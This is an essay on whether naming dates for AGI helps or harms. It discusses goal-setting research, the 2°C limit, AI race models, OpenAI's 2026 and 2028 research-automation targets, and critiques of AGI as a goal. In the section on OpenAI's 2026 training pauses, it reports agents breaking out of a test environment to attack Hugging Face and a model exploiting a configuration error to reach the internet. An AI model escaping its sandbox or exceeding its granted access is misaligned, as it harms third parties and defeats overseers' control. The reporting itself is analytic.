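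*Goals Gone Wild* (Ordóñez, Schweitzer and colleagues, 2009) argues that specific goals have serious side effects that researchers and managers tend to overlook. People neglect whatever the goal leaves out, take bigger risks and are more tempted to cheat. The article's best-known example is the Ford Pinto, which Ford wanted to weigh under 2,000 pounds, cost under $2,000 and be on sale in 1970. Managers approved it without completing safety checks, and its fuel tank could catch fire in a rear-end collision.

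Locke and Latham replied the same year in *Has Goal Setting Gone Wild, or Have Its Attackers Abandoned Good Scholarship?* They accused their critics of relying on anecdotes and misreporting research, and argued that the harm comes from badly chosen goals, which managers can correct. Their objection to the anecdotes is fair, since the Pinto had design and management problems besides its deadline, and a few scandals can't show how often goals cause harm.

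But the critics also had experimental evidence. Schweitzer, Ordóñez and Douma (2004) asked people to make words from sets of letters and mark their own work. People given a specific goal were more likely to overstate their results than people asked only to do their best, particularly if they had just missed the goal. A company that narrowly misses a publicly announced date for AGI could also be tempted to overstate its results, and a vague definition of AGI would make that easier.

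### The 2°C limit

The best-documented number of this kind is the 2°C limit on global warming. The economist William Nordhaus suggested in the 1970s that warming of more than two or three degrees would take the climate outside the range of the past several hundred thousand years. European ministers adopted 2°C as a limit in 1996. Climate negotiators first agreed on a threshold for dangerous climate change in the 2009 Copenhagen Accord (Barrett and Dannenberg, 2013). The accord attributed the 2°C figure to "the scientific view".

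Hurlstone and colleagues object that there is no such scientific view. Scientists agree that dangerous thresholds exist, but not on where they are. One estimate of the carbon dioxide concentration at which the large polar ice sheets could collapse ranges from 350 to 550 parts per million. In *A scientific critique of the two-degree climate change target*, Knutti and colleagues (2016) likewise point out that no scientific assessment has shown 2°C of warming to be safe. Politicians chose it partly because it seemed ambitious and achievable.

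In *Ditch the 2 °C warming goal*, Victor and Kennel (2014) added the practical objection that average temperature responds slowly to what governments do, so governments can promise to meet the limit long before anyone can hold them to it. Victor and Kennel preferred several indicators, including the heat content of the oceans.

Even so, the limit has been useful. Researchers have used it to calculate how much more carbon dioxide the world can emit, and from that when emissions have to reach zero. Under the Paris Agreement of 2015, governments submit national plans, and anyone can add these up and compare the total with the limit. The limit also stayed in use after negotiators considered tightening it. They were already discussing 1.5°C a year after Copenhagen, and the Paris Agreement includes both figures.

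The 2°C limit hasn't persuaded governments to do enough. Their pledges under the Paris Agreement are too small to meet it, and the experiments suggest that actual cuts will be smaller than pledged. According to Climate Central, Barrett thinks countries will have an incentive to do too little unless uncertainty about the threshold is close to zero, which he believes science can't achieve.

The 2°C limit shows that people can organise a lot of work around a number that isn't scientifically exact. But we can measure how close we are to 2°C with thermometers, and stopping at 2.1°C is still better than 2.5°C, while a date for AGI has neither advantage. A target date for AGI is also something builders would try to reach, preferably before their competitors, rather than a limit for everyone to stay below.

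### A race between speed and safety

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) uses a mathematical model to study how competition affects safety. In the model, several teams are trying to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability level, *c*, drawn at random between 0 and a maximum, μ, and chooses a safety level, *s*, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest value of *c* − *s* wins, so precautions slow a team down. The winner's AI then works safely with probability *s* and causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*.

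A team gets 1 point if it builds a safe AI and 0 if anybody causes a disaster. If a rival builds a safe AI, the team gets 1 − *e*, where *e* measures enmity. At *e* = 0 the team doesn't mind who builds a safe AI, and at *e* = 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Suppose no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. A team that cuts its safety slightly is more likely to beat its rivals, but also more likely to cause a disaster if it wins. When these two effects balance, the teams are at a Nash equilibrium, meaning that no team can do better by changing only its own choice. With *n* teams, the equilibrium safety level is *s* = μ/(*en*), or complete safety if that number is above 1.

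With two teams, full enmity and μ = 1, each team chooses a safety level of one half, and the chance of disaster is 50%. With five teams it is 80%. Armstrong and colleagues also solve the model for teams that know their own capability and for teams that know every team's. Setting μ to 1 in their formulas gives the following chances of disaster.

| What each team knows | 2 teams, *e* = 1 | 5 teams, *e* = 1 | 2 teams, *e* = 0.5 | 5 teams, *e* = 0.5 |
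| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Nobody's capability | 50% | 80% | 0% | 60% |
| Only its own | 67% | 83% | 56% | 72% |
| Everybody's | 67% | 83% | 42% | 67% |

In these cases, more teams and more enmity make a disaster more likely, although extra teams can lower the risk if teams know only their own capability and capability matters much more than risk-taking. The winner is then likely to be a strong team that doesn't need to cut corners. More surprisingly, the risk is lowest when teams don't know their own or each other's capabilities. A team that learns it is weak knows it can win only by taking risks, and a leader that learns a rival is close behind has to cut precautions to stay ahead.

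The model doesn't include a target date, so it can't show that announcing one makes a race worse. An announcement could still matter by giving competitors information. If a company says it aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028, as OpenAI has, competitors may conclude that it is further ahead than they thought. But they would learn less than the teams in the model do, because companies can announce ambitious dates whatever their real progress.

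The model also assumes that every precaution slows development. In practice, some safety work makes a system more useful, and customers or regulators can punish a careless company long before anyone builds AGI. Both would weaken the incentive to cut corners, though probably not remove it.

### Would a shared date make builders hurry?

In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) analysed the choices of 338 online participants who played a race of this kind in pairs, as rival companies. In every round, each player chose Safe development, which moved them forward one step, or Unsafe development, which moved them 1.5 steps and paid more right away. The player ahead at the end won a large prize. Choosing Unsafe more often increased the chance that the winner would suffer a setback and lose everything, to a maximum of 10%,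 60% or 90%.

Before running the experiment, Fernández Domingos and Han predicted that people would play more safely if the maximum risk was 90% than if it was 60%, and that people's general attitude to risk would affect their choices. The results supported neither prediction. They then looked for other patterns and found that players were more likely to choose Unsafe after their rival had done so. When the two were level and a player had just chosen Safe, the player's odds of choosing Unsafe next were about 1.8 times as high if the rival had chosen Unsafe rather than Safe.

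The evidence on falling behind is weaker than the paper's title suggests. After a round in which both players chose Safe, players further behind were more likely to switch to Unsafe, but the effect was statistically significant in only one of the two main versions of the analysis. After a round in which a player chose Unsafe and the rival chose Safe, the estimate was slightly in the opposite direction. Fernández Domingos and Han did not plan this analysis in advance, so someone needs to repeat the experiment before we rely on the result.

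They also did not vary what players knew about when the race would end. Every pair played at least five rounds, after which each round had a 20% chance of being the last. No study seems to directly test whether a shared date for AGI makes builders less careful or helps others prepare, so everything here applies to AGI only by analogy. A direct test could give some pairs a public finishing date and others only a range, and add a third group of players who have to build defences before somebody wins.

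Another important weakness of the analogy is that players in the threshold experiments could not change the threshold or the deadline. A shared date for AGI could bring AGI sooner, as a confident forecast can, and leave everyone else less time to prepare.

The same year would still plausibly affect the two groups differently. A hospital that finishes its preparations a year early loses some money but doesn't endanger anyone else. An AI company that skips tests to finish a year early puts other people at risk and gives its competitors a reason to skip tests too. A government could therefore set deadlines for specific preparations, such as having backup systems in place by the end of 2027, without saying when it expects AGI. Hospitals and power companies could coordinate around these dates, and AI companies would learn little from them about how close their rivals are to AGI.

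## Dates that have been named, and what became of them

In October 2025 OpenAI announced that it aimed to have an "automated AI research intern" by September 2026 and a "true automated AI researcher" by March 2028. The first date has passed, and OpenAI claims to have met that goal. Most of the famous earlier dates named in AI were missed, though famous dates may not be typical.

### OpenAI's two goals

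Sam Altman gave two reasons for publishing the dates. He wrote on X that OpenAI "may totally fail at this goal", but that the possible effects were so great that being open about it was in the public interest. When someone asked him on a livestream when AGI would happen, he gave the other reason, that the term had become "hugely overloaded". OpenAI would define and aim for an automated researcher rather than "satisfy everyone with a definition for AGI", according to TechRadar's *OpenAI roadmap revealed* (2025).

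An automated researcher is easier to check than AGI, because OpenAI can watch one at work in-house and doesn't have to decide whether the definition includes work such as nursing. But the new terms also needed definitions. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, described an intern that would significantly speed up human research and a later system that could run research projects independently, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI targets full-scale autonomous AI researcher by early 2028*. Both descriptions were loose, and neither included a test. People also quickly confused the targets with forecasts. A reporter at The Information called them a "very specific prediction", although Altman had called them goals and said that OpenAI might fail.

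OpenAI's descriptions of both goals changed over the following year. The March 2026 wording in the table comes from Heaven's *OpenAI is throwing everything into building a fully automated researcher* (2026), and the June wording comes from Altman and Pachocki.

| When | Goal for September 2026 | Goal for March 2028 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| October 2025 | "Automated AI research intern", running on hundreds of thousands of AI chips | "True automated AI researcher" |
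| March 2026 | "Autonomous" intern that handles tasks a person would need a few days for | A full research system made of many agents |
| June 2026 | Not mentioned | AI systems "may" be doing "a significant fraction of our research" in tandem with people |
| September 2026 | System that does well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days | Automated AI researcher that works under human supervision |

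The "few days" standard for the intern was public six months before OpenAI claimed to have met it, so the company didn't invent it after seeing the results. But "autonomous" had become "under human direction", which is easier to achieve.

Altman and Pachocki presented the June statement about 2028 as an "internal belief" about what may have happened by then, which makes it closer to a forecast than a retreat from the original goal. It looks like a retreat because an AI that did a third of OpenAI's research alongside people might satisfy it without being a "true" automated researcher. In September OpenAI returned to the original goal but added human supervision. It still hasn't specified how much of a project the system must do without help, so in March 2028 it could plausibly announce either success or failure on the same evidence.

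### Did the research intern arrive?

On 6 September 2026, OpenAI announced in *Research acceleration: The view inside OpenAI* that it had reached the first goal "according to our measurements". It published a good deal of data about how its researchers use coding agents, which are AI systems that write and run programs, but it did not say what result would count as reaching the goal.

OpenAI used an AI classifier to judge whether agents had succeeded at tasks from its researchers. The most useful figure is for tasks that would have taken a person four to eight hours. Over the previous six months, more than half of the successful ones involved at least one human intervention. A task that takes a skilled researcher a few days is several times longer. Human interns need help too, so these interventions don't contradict OpenAI's claim, but its definition of an intern sets no limit on how much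 help the system can have.

On 18 November, OpenAI released better estimates of how often agents complete a task on their own, in *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026).

| Human time the task would take | March 2026 | October 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Two to four hours | 23% | 46% |
| Four to eight hours | 13% | 35% |

A month after the deadline, agents working alone were therefore failing at about two thirds of the tasks that would take a person most of a working day. OpenAI could fairly reply that it had promised the equivalent of an intern, and interns rarely work unsupervised for days.

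The rise since March is hard to interpret because researchers may have changed which tasks they delegate, as OpenAI warned, according to Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la* (2026). In an invented example, if agents always succeed at 80% of routine tasks and 10% of difficult ones, raising the routine share of delegated tasks from a fifth to half lifts the overall success rate from 24% to 45%, even though the agents are no better. Researchers who trust their agents more may instead give them harder work, in which case the published figures understate the improvement.

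Success rates also varied widely by type of work. Agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring a training run, 35% that involved launching one, and 25% that involved writing code for the systems that serve models to users. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* (2026) gives 69% for communication and 58% for analysis between August and October. A single average for "research" doesn't show these differences, just as a total AGI score doesn't show that a system lacks memory.

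Another figure attracted more attention. By mid-August, OpenAI's research organisation was using 3.1 agent-workdays for every workday of human labour. OpenAI measured how long the agents ran, and an agent can run for hours without producing anything useful. Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work*, nevertheless described the figure as more than three days of research output for each day that people produced. eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here* (2026) interprets it more carefully, as a measure of how much work OpenAI hands to agents rather than how many researchers they could replace.

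OpenAI's researchers find the agents valuable. In one internal survey, 27 out of 28 preferred working with the newest internal model to having a mid-career human engineer and a model from 2024. In another, the median researcher would have given up 40% of the team's staff to keep the agents for three months. These are hypothetical choices by people who build the product, but they are still some evidence that the agents help more than they hinder.

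The important question for the 2028 goal is who comes up with the ideas. According to Infobae, the pretraining researchers behind GPT-6 Astra credited people with every idea they named as central. For GPT-6.2 Astra, released on 18 November, some of them said they had developed ideas in conversation with Codex, OpenAI's coding assistant. One credited Codex with key insights. Another had thought of the main idea himself, but it worked well only after Codex suggested a change. Researchers in post-training and safety monitoring still attributed all their ideas to people. Some researchers complained that agents lacked research taste and produced "AI slop", while one had no confidence that people would stay ahead at generating ideas for much longer.

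There is little sign so far that this activity has sharply accelerated improvement in the finished models. OpenAI's models gained 16.4 points a year from August 2025 on the company's internal index of capabilities, compared with 14 points a year on Epoch AI's index since late 2024. TechRadar notes that the two indexes combine different tests, so even this small difference may mean nothing.

OpenAI's claim to have built an intern is plausible under its September definition, but nobody outside the company can confirm it. The target gave the public something specific to ask about, and when the date arrived OpenAI published its evidence, including figures that weaken the claim. Altman's promise of openness has therefore held up better than his hope of replacing AGI with a clearer goal. Willison thinks recursive self-improvement, in which AI speeds up the development of better AI, is OpenAI's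 "new AGI". If he is right, people will argue about the definition of that term as they did about AGI.

### What the 2026 pauses did to March 2028

OpenAI twice stopped training its most advanced models in 2026. After a July incident in which its agents broke out of a test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, it paused reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) for two weeks on the latest models it intended to release. Heath (2026), in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training*, reported that it was also shifting resources towards safety. The second pause began in September, after a research model exploited a configuration error to gain limited internet access. It lasted 11 days (The Tribune, *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*), and training resumed on 1 October (The Straits Times, *OpenAI resumes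 frontier AI training after security overhaul*, 2026).

The pauses together lasted about 25 days, or 3% of the 29 months between Altman's announcement and the end of March 2028. A project of that length could easily make up the time. OpenAI restated the March 2028 date on 6 September, after the first pause, and claimed "strong progress" towards it. It does not seem to have changed the date between then and early December.

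The pauses also stopped less work than one might expect. On 7 August, OpenAI restricted Astra to more secure research environments because the model might have critical hacking abilities. In the following week, the computing power allocated to Astra-class models in the training that OpenAI analysed fell by 59%. But researchers found other uses for the chips, and increased allocation to other models offset about 85% of that drop. Pausing one model may therefore do little to slow AI research if its hardware is used for other models.

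Greg Brockman said that OpenAI had paused a quarter of its production engineering projects during a security sprint, according to Business Today's *Sam Altman warns of AI takeover*. Documented work on safety and alignment rose by 77% between January and September, partly because existing researchers moved from other areas. Even so, OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra seven weeks after training resumed.

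More importantly, the date now depends on conditions. OpenAI acknowledged in September that it didn't know how to reach full recursive self-improvement safely, and promised to slow down or stop if it could not adequately safeguard its systems. On the same day, Pachocki wrote that no laboratory had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling at full speed for much longer. Kahn reports that Pachocki hoped voluntary slowdowns would become common.

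Altman and Brockman went further in an essay of 30 November. The Free Press Journal's *ChatGPT Turns 4* (2026) reports that they want developers to show they have adequate safeguards before passing each of a series of capability thresholds. They would base the thresholds partly on "perplexity", a measure of how badly a model predicts text. They also wrote that the September pause had been a real competitive disadvantage.

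If OpenAI keeps to this policy, it could miss March 2028 for a good reason. Outsiders would find it hard to tell whether it had chosen to wait or couldn't build the system, since it would probably talk about safety either way. OpenAI could reduce that doubt by publishing, before the date, which safeguards it requires and how far its research system has progressed without them.

OpenAI's target also conflicts somewhat with what its leaders now want from everyone else. Altman said it would be "very bad" if AI companies treated the next four years as they had treated the last four. March 2028 falls within the period he was warning about. A company can sincerely want a general slowdown and still work towards an ambitious date until its rivals agree to slow down, but those rivals can justify continuing in the same way.

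### Dates addressed to governments

Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind has also moved his estimate earlier. In January 2026 he put AGI five to ten years away. In May he told Axios that he still broadly expected it around 2030 but now thought 2029 was possible. He explained that he had grown more confident that the industry had found the right technical path, and cited working AI agents as his main evidence.

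He gave this interview shortly after closing Google's developer conference with the remark that humanity was in the "foothills of the singularity". He told Axios that he had chosen such "provocative" terms partly to make governments, economists and the public prepare more urgently. He was explaining his language, which is different from admitting that he had picked 2029 for effect. He also told Semafor that he wanted to be authentic about what he was thinking.

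Hassabis gave 2029 as a possibility at the early end of his range, so AGI arriving in 2031 would not prove him wrong. His request to governments did not depend on the exact year. He called for faster work on safety and treated the next year of AI agents as a "practice run". But officials may take the request less seriously if 2029 passes without AGI.

Campaigners for international limits on AI chose a deadline that doesn't depend on any forecast of AGI. The *Global Call for AI Red Lines*, launched in September 2025, urged governments to agree "by the end of 2026" on things that AI must never do or be used for, with strong means of enforcement. Three organisations, including the French Center for AI Safety, ran the campaign, and more than 200 prominent people signed the call. The campaigners argued that meaningful human control would become harder in the coming years, so governments had to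 act while they still could.

With less than a month left, no such agreement appears to exist. OpenAI was still proposing shared thresholds on 30 November, and Pachocki had complained in September that governments needed to make international coordination a top priority. Fifteen months was a very short time to reach an agreement. The European Union, with institutions and procedures already in place, took more than three years to turn its proposed AI Act into law. The campaign also had to settle what the limits should be because, according to Wikipedia's *Global call for AI red lines*, the letter didn't call for specific ones.

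Leaving out the details probably made it easier to collect signatures, but it left governments without a text to accept or reject by the deadline. The date did give supporters a shared time to ask what governments had done. If the campaigners name another year in January and still have no draft, officials will have less reason to take the second deadline seriously.

### Twenty years, and ten years

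Herbert Simon, one of the founders of AI, wrote in *The Shape of Automation for Men and Management* (1965) that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a man can do. The threshold in his forecast was close to what AI Impacts now calls full automation of labour. The forecast was wrong, as no machine in 1985 could do the job of a cleaner or a surgeon.

Simon had some reason for his confidence, because he, Allen Newell and Cliff Shaw had built programs that proved theorems in logic and solved puzzles. He expected the same methods to extend to other kinds of thinking. In 1957 he had also predicted that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years, but it took forty years for one to beat the champion, when IBM's Deep Blue defeated Garry Kasparov in 1997. Simon also badly underestimated how much harder ordinary tasks such as seeing and walking would be for machines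 than proving theorems.

Forecasts like these helped AI researchers look important but also made them easy to criticize. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus began a 1965 paper for RAND, *Alchemy and Artificial Intelligence*, with Simon's earlier predictions and argued that the field had little to justify them. In 1973 the mathematician James Lighthill told a British research council that AI had fallen far short of its promises, and support for the field in Britain shrank. Simon's twenty-year deadline was still twelve years away, so missing it can't have caused those cuts, which came from a general habit of promising too much.

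Japan's Fifth Generation project is a better comparison with OpenAI's goals because it was a funded target. In 1982 the Ministry of International Trade and Industry began a ten-year programme to build computers that would reason from large stores of knowledge and converse in ordinary language. The project's engineers based them on logic programming, in which a programmer states facts and rules and the machine works out what follows, and on special hardware that ran many of these inferences at once.

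The project produced working parallel computers and a programming language for them, and it trained a generation of Japanese researchers, but it did not produce machines that could converse as people do. Meanwhile, ordinary commercial computers had become so fast that few customers wanted special hardware. *The New York Times* reported that when the ten years ended in 1992, after the government had spent more than $400 million, the ministry offered the software free to anyone.

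A fixed ten-year plan protected the researchers from changes of fashion, which may be why they completed so much of what they set out to build. It also tied them to logic programming, which they had chosen in 1982. A team with a learning goal, such as comparing several approaches, could have dropped logic programming once the evidence no longer supported it.

Japan's announcement also prompted heavy spending abroad, although Japan went on to miss its date. Partly in response, Britain started the Alvey programme in 1983, and the American defence research agency DARPA started its Strategic Computing Initiative the same year, spending about $1 billion over a decade. This is about the closest historical parallel to the worry that one company's target date for AI will make others hurry, although nobody in the 1980s had to worry that a rival's success would be dangerous in itself.

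### Are AGI dates always twenty years away?

Simon's "twenty years" later became a standing joke about the field. In *How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To* (2012), Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala tested whether predictions do tend to fall around that distance. Of 95 predictions that gave a date for human-level AI, over a third placed it 15 to 25 years after the prediction. A date in that range is close enough to interest people who fund research, but nobody will check it soon.

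They also concluded, mistakenly, that experts' dates looked just like everyone else's. AI Impacts later found that they had misread a spreadsheet column, which recorded how each person had reached the prediction, not whether the person was an expert. The public dataset did not divide people into experts and non-experts. People often cite this study to support the claim that AI researchers know no more than the public, and the mistake is a reason to distrust that claim.

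The joke no longer fits the most prominent dates. OpenAI's target is 16 months away, and Shane Legg's forecast covers the next two years. People who name dates this near can expect to face the result, which gives them some incentive to be careful. The Forecasting Research Institute's medians of 2047 and 2050 are 21 and 24 years away, so they still fit the old pattern. That doesn't show they are wrong, since a careful forecast can also land there.

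### AI 2027

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) is a month-by-month story about an imaginary company, OpenBrain, that builds a superhuman coder in March 2027 and superintelligence by the end of that year. The story then splits into two endings, one in which people slow down and one in which the race continues and AI kills everyone.

When work on the AI 2027 scenario began in 2024, Daniel Kokotajlo's median year for the rapid acceleration at its centre was 2027. By publication in April 2025, his median had moved to 2028, and the other authors' medians were later still. Scott Alexander, a co-author, explained that they kept 2027 because it was still Kokotajlo's most likely year and because changing it would have been annoying. He suggested treating AI 2027 as a fast but credible scenario, faster than about four in five possible outcomes.

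These are defensible reasons. A detailed story needs a date, and the most likely year is a sensible choice. Moving the plot back a year would also have meant changing the technology, chip supply and politics in every scene. But the year is in the title, where a reader would naturally take it for the date the authors expected. Few people who saw the title also read Alexander's explanation.

The press mostly read it that way. In January 2026, after Kokotajlo said that progress was somewhat slower than in the scenario, *The Guardian* reported that a leading AI expert had delayed his timeline for AI's possible destruction of humanity. His median had moved about two years, from 2028 to about 2030, but the change looked like three years to anyone who took the 2027 in the title as his earlier estimate. The AI Futures Project published a clarification and added a note to the scenario, explaining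 that 2027 had been the most likely year and that the medians were later.

In February 2026 the group graded the scenario's predictions for 2025. Quantitative measures such as benchmark scores and revenue had advanced at about 65% of the predicted pace, while most of the qualitative predictions were roughly on track. If everything continued at 65% of the predicted pace, the superhuman coder would arrive in about March 2028, 35 months after publication instead of 23. This estimate is rough because progress in the scenario speeds up as AI takes over the research, so an early delay could grow or shrink.

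In January, newspapers described Kokotajlo as abandoning 2027. By November, 2027 was the group's central forecast for a superhuman AI researcher, so the January headlines had been a poor reason to stop preparing.

*AI 2027* reached people that a probability distribution probably would not have reached. US Vice President JD Vance said in May 2025 that he had read it. Unlike Simon's one sentence, it also made enough specific claims for its authors to grade. But publishing the scenario put their reputation at more risk than their actual forecasts required. If 2028 begins without superintelligence, many people will remember that *AI 2027* was wrong, although its authors always thought that outcome more likely than not.

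### Why successes may be missing from the record

Armstrong and Sotala collected predictions of something that had not happened by 2012, so every date in their collection had either failed already or not yet arrived. The collection could not have contained a success, however good the forecasters were. Adding up these cases therefore doesn't show that dates for AI usually fail.

People also remember overconfident forecasts better than overcautious ones. Simon's twenty-year forecast appears in many histories of AI, but few people will quote the researchers who, in 2023, doubted that AI could solve a Millennium Prize problem within ten years. Both forecasts were wrong, and a list of famous mistakes that includes only the first kind will make it seem that AI always advances more slowly than predicted.

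Successful preparation is even easier to miss. Before 1 January 2000, companies and governments spent billions of dollars repairing software that stored years as two digits. Little went wrong that night, and many people decided that the danger had been exaggerated. They may have been partly right, because some countries that did much less also had few problems. But any failures that the repairs prevented went unseen. If hospitals prepare for an AI-run cyberattack by the end of 2027 and then withstand one, it may not even be reported.

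For companies' own targets, the bias probably runs in the opposite direction. OpenAI had good reason to announce that it had met its intern goal and would have had less reason to publicise a failure, despite Altman's promises of openness. Companies also set many internal dates that outsiders never hear about. A fair estimate of how often dates are met would need a list made before anyone knew the results. OpenAI's March 2028 goal belongs on such a list, because Altman announced it 29 months in advance and admitted that the company might fail.

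## Researchers' objections to AGI, and to one date for it, as a goal

Some researchers think AGI could be the wrong goal even if a company set a realistic date and met it. Some think the concept is too vague to guide research, while others think reaching AGI would change little by itself. Most of them wrote in 2025 or early 2026, so we can check some of their reasoning against what AI systems have done since.

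### Six traps

Borhane Blili-Hamelin and 15 co-authors made the broadest case against AGI as a goal in a position paper for the 2025 International Conference on Machine Learning, *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research*. They describe six "traps" that make it harder for researchers to choose good goals and to tell hype from reality. They argue that talk of AGI makes each trap worse, but they don't claim that it created them.

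Blili-Hamelin and colleagues describe an "illusion of consensus", in which people use the same term and wrongly assume that they share a goal. Their example is the many news stories, marketing materials and research papers whose writers repeat claims about AGI without asking what it means. The problem is real, since whether a system counts as AGI can depend on whether one uses the definition in OpenAI's Charter or Shane Legg's definition of minimal AGI. But a vague concept can still guide planning. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues also discuss privacy, which people have never agreed how to define, and consider the disagreement useful because it lets the idea adapt to new technology. Legislators passed privacy laws anyway, by specifying what companies may do with particular data. A government could similarly prepare for AGI by listing the abilities that worry it.

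"Supercharging bad science" happens when a goal is so vague that no result could count against it. In the paper's example, researchers found that a model could link objects with their wider visual context and took this as evidence of "imagination", without considering whether the ability resembled human imagination. Researchers also often explore their data first and then present their findings as the results of a planned test. Fixed tests such as the ARC puzzles reduce this problem, but Blili-Hamelin and colleagues doubt that the ARC tests do more good than harm, because the publicity encourages companies to chase the top score. Their concern gained some support in September 2026, when OpenAI publicised the more favourable of GPT-6 Astra's two scores.

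"Presuming value-neutrality" means treating a goal as purely technical when it depends on ethical or political choices. The paper's example is "universal intelligence", which Legg and Marcus Hutter defined in 2007 as an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. Their formula covers every environment a computer could simulate and gives simpler ones more weight. This weighting is a value judgment, even though it looks neutral, because a hospital and a chess club would choose different weights. Any test with a total score has the same problem. For example, people disagreed about how much memory should count in Hendrycks and colleagues' test.

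In a "goal lottery", incentives or luck decide which goals a field adopts, whatever their merit. The paper's example is OpenAI's definition of AGI by economic value, which suits a business but leaves out much that people care about. Its other example is that researchers neglected neural networks for decades while the industry invested in expert systems, which follow hand-written rules. Neural networks recovered partly because chips suited to parallel processing happened to be available. Luck can therefore help good ideas as well as hold them back, and a goal that incentives favoured isn't necessarily a bad one.

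The term "generality debt" is modelled on technical debt, the extra work that programmers create for later by taking shortcuts. Developers incur it when they rely on a system's supposed generality to put off deciding what the system is for. The paper lists eight meanings of "generality" in machine learning, including the variety of tasks, the variety of data and success on unseen data. Margaret Mitchell, a co-author, gave an example in an interview with Hendrix (2025), *Should AGI Really Be the Goal of Artificial Intelligence Research?* Developers train a model on newspapers, fan fiction and pictures of cats, she said, and call the mixture general without examining what is in it. Developers can't properly test a system for uses that nobody has specified. Postponing such decisions isn't always a mistake, though, because makers of personal computers also left most uses to their customers.

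The trap of "normalized exclusion" is keeping people and whole disciplines out of the choice of goals. The paper's example is the $100 billion profit test in OpenAI's agreement with Microsoft. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues doubt that an emphasis on profit will lead to the most useful products, especially for minority groups. Mitchell used to work on technology that helps people do particular things, and she told Hendrix that talk of AGI pushes such aims aside. This trap probably depends less than the others on the term "AGI", because only rich organisations could afford to train the largest models even if they called their goal something else.

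Three of the traps clearly apply to a date as well as to the concept. Attaching an exact year to AGI deepens the illusion of consensus, because it suggests that people agree on what will happen in that year. The goal lottery applies because a year can be chosen for reasons unrelated to how hard AGI is to build. In January 2025 Masayoshi Son, the head of the investment company SoftBank, told President Trump to expect AGI within his term, which ends in January 2029. A presidential term is a natural deadline for someone who wants a president's support. A near date also adds to generality debt by giving people a reason to leave difficult problems for AGI to solve. The link with bad science is weaker, though a deadline can tempt people to overstate results. Value-neutrality and exclusion mainly concern what the goal is and who chooses it, although a short deadline also leaves less time to consult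 anyone.

The paper makes three recommendations:

- State scientific, engineering and social goals much more specifically.
- Pursue many goals by many approaches, and divide computing power more evenly among them.
- Give more communities and disciplines a say in choosing the goals.

Blili-Hamelin and colleagues also consider the reply that researchers should define AGI better instead of abandoning it. They admit they can't rule this out, but their main answer is that people like AGI because it gives the field a single unifying vision, which conflicts with pursuing many goals. If the field insists on one overall aim, they propose supporting and benefiting human beings. That aim is even vaguer than AGI, and OpenAI already says its mission is to benefit everyone, so their first recommendation is much more useful.

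In a footnote, they accept that strong consensus may be crucial when people have to act together, as on climate change. Preparing for dangerous AI could be another such case, so their argument works better against AGI as a research goal than against a shared deadline for governments to prepare.

Mitchell advised policymakers to ask what AI should be useful for, and what someone would have to demonstrate to show that it is. In March 2025 she also predicted that organisations would soon claim to have reached AGI, because so much money had gone into it, and eighteen months later OpenAI's president welcomed the AGI era.

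### Would anything happen when AGI arrived?

The computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan expect the arrival of AGI to be a non-event. *AGI is not a milestone*, published in their newsletter AI Snake Oil in May 2025, contrasts AGI with the first nuclear weapon. Nobody could doubt that the bomb had exploded, and its use quickly changed the world. They expect people to disagree about when AGI has arrived, and they expect it to have no immediate effect on the economy.

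Kapoor and Narayanan's main reason is that technology affects the economy only when people adopt it. Electricity and computers took decades to spread because companies had to develop products, train workers and change how they operated. They conclude that OpenAI's definition describes the state of the world as well as the machine. Whether an AI can outperform a medical researcher, for example, depends partly on whether we let it run large experiments on people. We could therefore tell only in retrospect that a system had been AGI.

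They also distinguish capability, what a system can do, from power, what its surroundings allow it to do. Dario Amodei's definition of powerful AI includes both. An AI may be able to prove theorems whatever people decide, but they choose whether it can order materials or direct experiments.

If all this is right, a date for AGI is little use to anyone. Businesses and governments would learn nothing about what to do next from a company's announcement that it had built AGI. Racing China to AGI would also be pointless, since a lead of a few months matters little when adoption takes decades.

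OpenAI's contract with Microsoft was a counterexample to Kapoor and Narayanan's claim when they made it. The claim has held up better since April 2026, when the two companies stopped tying payments to AGI.

But slow adoption doesn't protect against deliberate misuse. Kapoor and Narayanan acknowledged in *AI as Normal Technology* in May 2026 that an attacker doesn't have to wait for organisations to adopt a technology. Their argument about misuse depends instead on whether an ability helps attackers more than defenders, and on how well society can withstand attacks. They would rather invest in society's resilience than restrict what companies may release. Resilience takes time to build, so a hospital still needs some idea of when attacks could come.

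AI research is another exception. A laboratory can adopt its own model in days, without waiting for hospitals or law firms to do so, and METR's estimate that Anthropic was progressing at twice its historical rate suggests this already matters. Kapoor and Narayanan conceded in 2025 that they could be wrong about recursive self-improvement, and called for early-warning systems to detect it. They added that definitions of AGI don't capture it, because a system could be AGI without improving itself quickly, or improve itself quickly without being AGI. This is a good argument for tracking how much research AI does, as OpenAI has begun to do, instead of waiting for AGI.

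The distinction between capability and power is useful, but people don't always control how much power a system has. For example, nobody at OpenAI decided to let its agents attack Hugging Face.

Refusing to set a date can also excuse delay. Kapoor and Narayanan tell policymakers to take a long view and warn them against complacency. But a ministry that plans to encourage "productive and safe diffusion" over several decades can postpone the work every year without missing a deadline.

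### Arguments that 2026 has weakened

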